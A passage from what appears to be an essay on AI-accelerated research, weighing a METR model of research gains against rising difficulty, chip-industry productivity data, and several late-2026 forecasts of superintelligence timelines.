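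### When gains outpace rising difficulty

A company that doubles its pace of progress may then continue at that new pace rather than keep accelerating toward an intelligence explosion. In a July 2026 METR note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

The condition is simple in outline. Suppose that each doubling of AI ability multiplies the amount of useful research by *m*, while each further doubling takes *g* times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes *g*/*m* times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if *m* is larger than *g* and slows down if it is smaller. In the calculation for the complexity brake, research capacity grew at a fixed rate whatever the researchers found. Here the discoveries themselves supply the capacity. If the first doubling takes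 a year:

| Gain in research, *m* | Rise in difficulty, *g* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4.5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 33 years |

Small differences in the two factors produce very different futures, and neither factor is known for AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, measured how much harder research had become in other fields by dividing the growth in an industry's performance by the number of people doing research on it. The paper found that research productivity in the American economy as a whole had halved about every thirteen years. Growth continued because the country kept adding researchers.

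"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports an eighteenfold rise in the number of researchers needed to double the number of components on a computer chip. That rise took place over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed about 15 per cent more researchers than the last (1.15²¹ ≈ 19). An AI system that became twice as capable might easily add more than 15 per cent to the research its makers could do, so this requirement seems easy to meet.

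But chip designers had feedback too. Engineers used each generation of chips to run the software that designed the next, and the industry still needed 15 per cent more people every time. That figure already accounts for the help the tools gave. AI could be different because the tools may replace researchers as well as assist them. An AI company could then run more copies of its best model instead of finding and training more people, as chip companies had to.

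Even then, research also needs experiments and human decisions that AI cannot speed up. If these account for a tenth of the original time, research can never run more than ten times as fast, by the same formula used for Anthropic's speed-up. METR looked for limits in algorithms, data and computing power, and saw no sign of a significant one in the next twelve months. It said it was not confident, because its view had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the details.

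One year of measurements can't show whether *m* exceeds *g*, because a pace that rises from 1 to 2 and stays there looks the same in its first year as one that goes on to 4 and 8. METR saw some signs that certain growth rates had recently risen further, which would be evidence for feedback. But it also thought the period before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look larger than it was.

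### The forecasts of November 2026

Several people who follow the subject closely changed their forecasts after METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely. Shlegeris thought there was about a one in three chance that AI companies would build superintelligence within a year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and whose estimates from biology had once pointed to 2050, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

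According to Anthropic's figures, the share of its research that Claude carries out from start to finish, with people supervising, rose from almost nothing early in the year to about a quarter in August. Extrapolating from these figures, Benjamin Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project, whose members Lifland and Kokotajlo produced the timelines discussed earlier, also expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

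Several of these forecasts rest largely on data from one company, so they are less independent than they appear. Todd also assumes that the remaining three-quarters of the work is like the first quarter. Companies usually automate the easiest tasks first, and the last few tasks limit the overall speed. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly, research would be ten times as fast, and raising that share to 99 per cent would multiply the speed by ten again.

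The writer Ramez Naam had made the contrary case in September, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat while its models were improving quickly on other tests. If he is right, the gains have been largest where answers are easy to check. METR's finding in the following months is compatible with this, because it applies to well-specified tasks, and METR said it was less sure how far the acceleration extended to broader work. Naam's reading doesn't explain the Riemann proof, which addressed a real research problem, although one with a checkable answer.

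The sceptics' forecasts have not done well on this measure. In *AI 2027*, AI research reaches double speed in early 2027, which many readers thought was far too soon. If METR is right, Anthropic reached that speed a few months earlier than the scenario predicted. The later parts of the scenario remain untested. In 2025, Brookings claimed that AI agents were nowhere near matching a human technician at AI research, but this was out of date little more than a year later.

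Waiting a year will also leave the question open. Suppose an observer finds two estimates of the chance of superintelligence by November 2027 equally credible: Shlegeris's one in three and a sceptic's one in fifty. If none has appeared by then, the sceptic will have given that outcome a 98 per cent chance and Shlegeris 67 per cent, so the observer should lower her confidence in Shlegeris only from 50 to about 40 per cent. A second assessment like METR's would be more informative. If the pace were still close to twice the old one, that would suggest a single step up. If it were three or four times the old one, that would suggest that each improvement was helping to produce the next.
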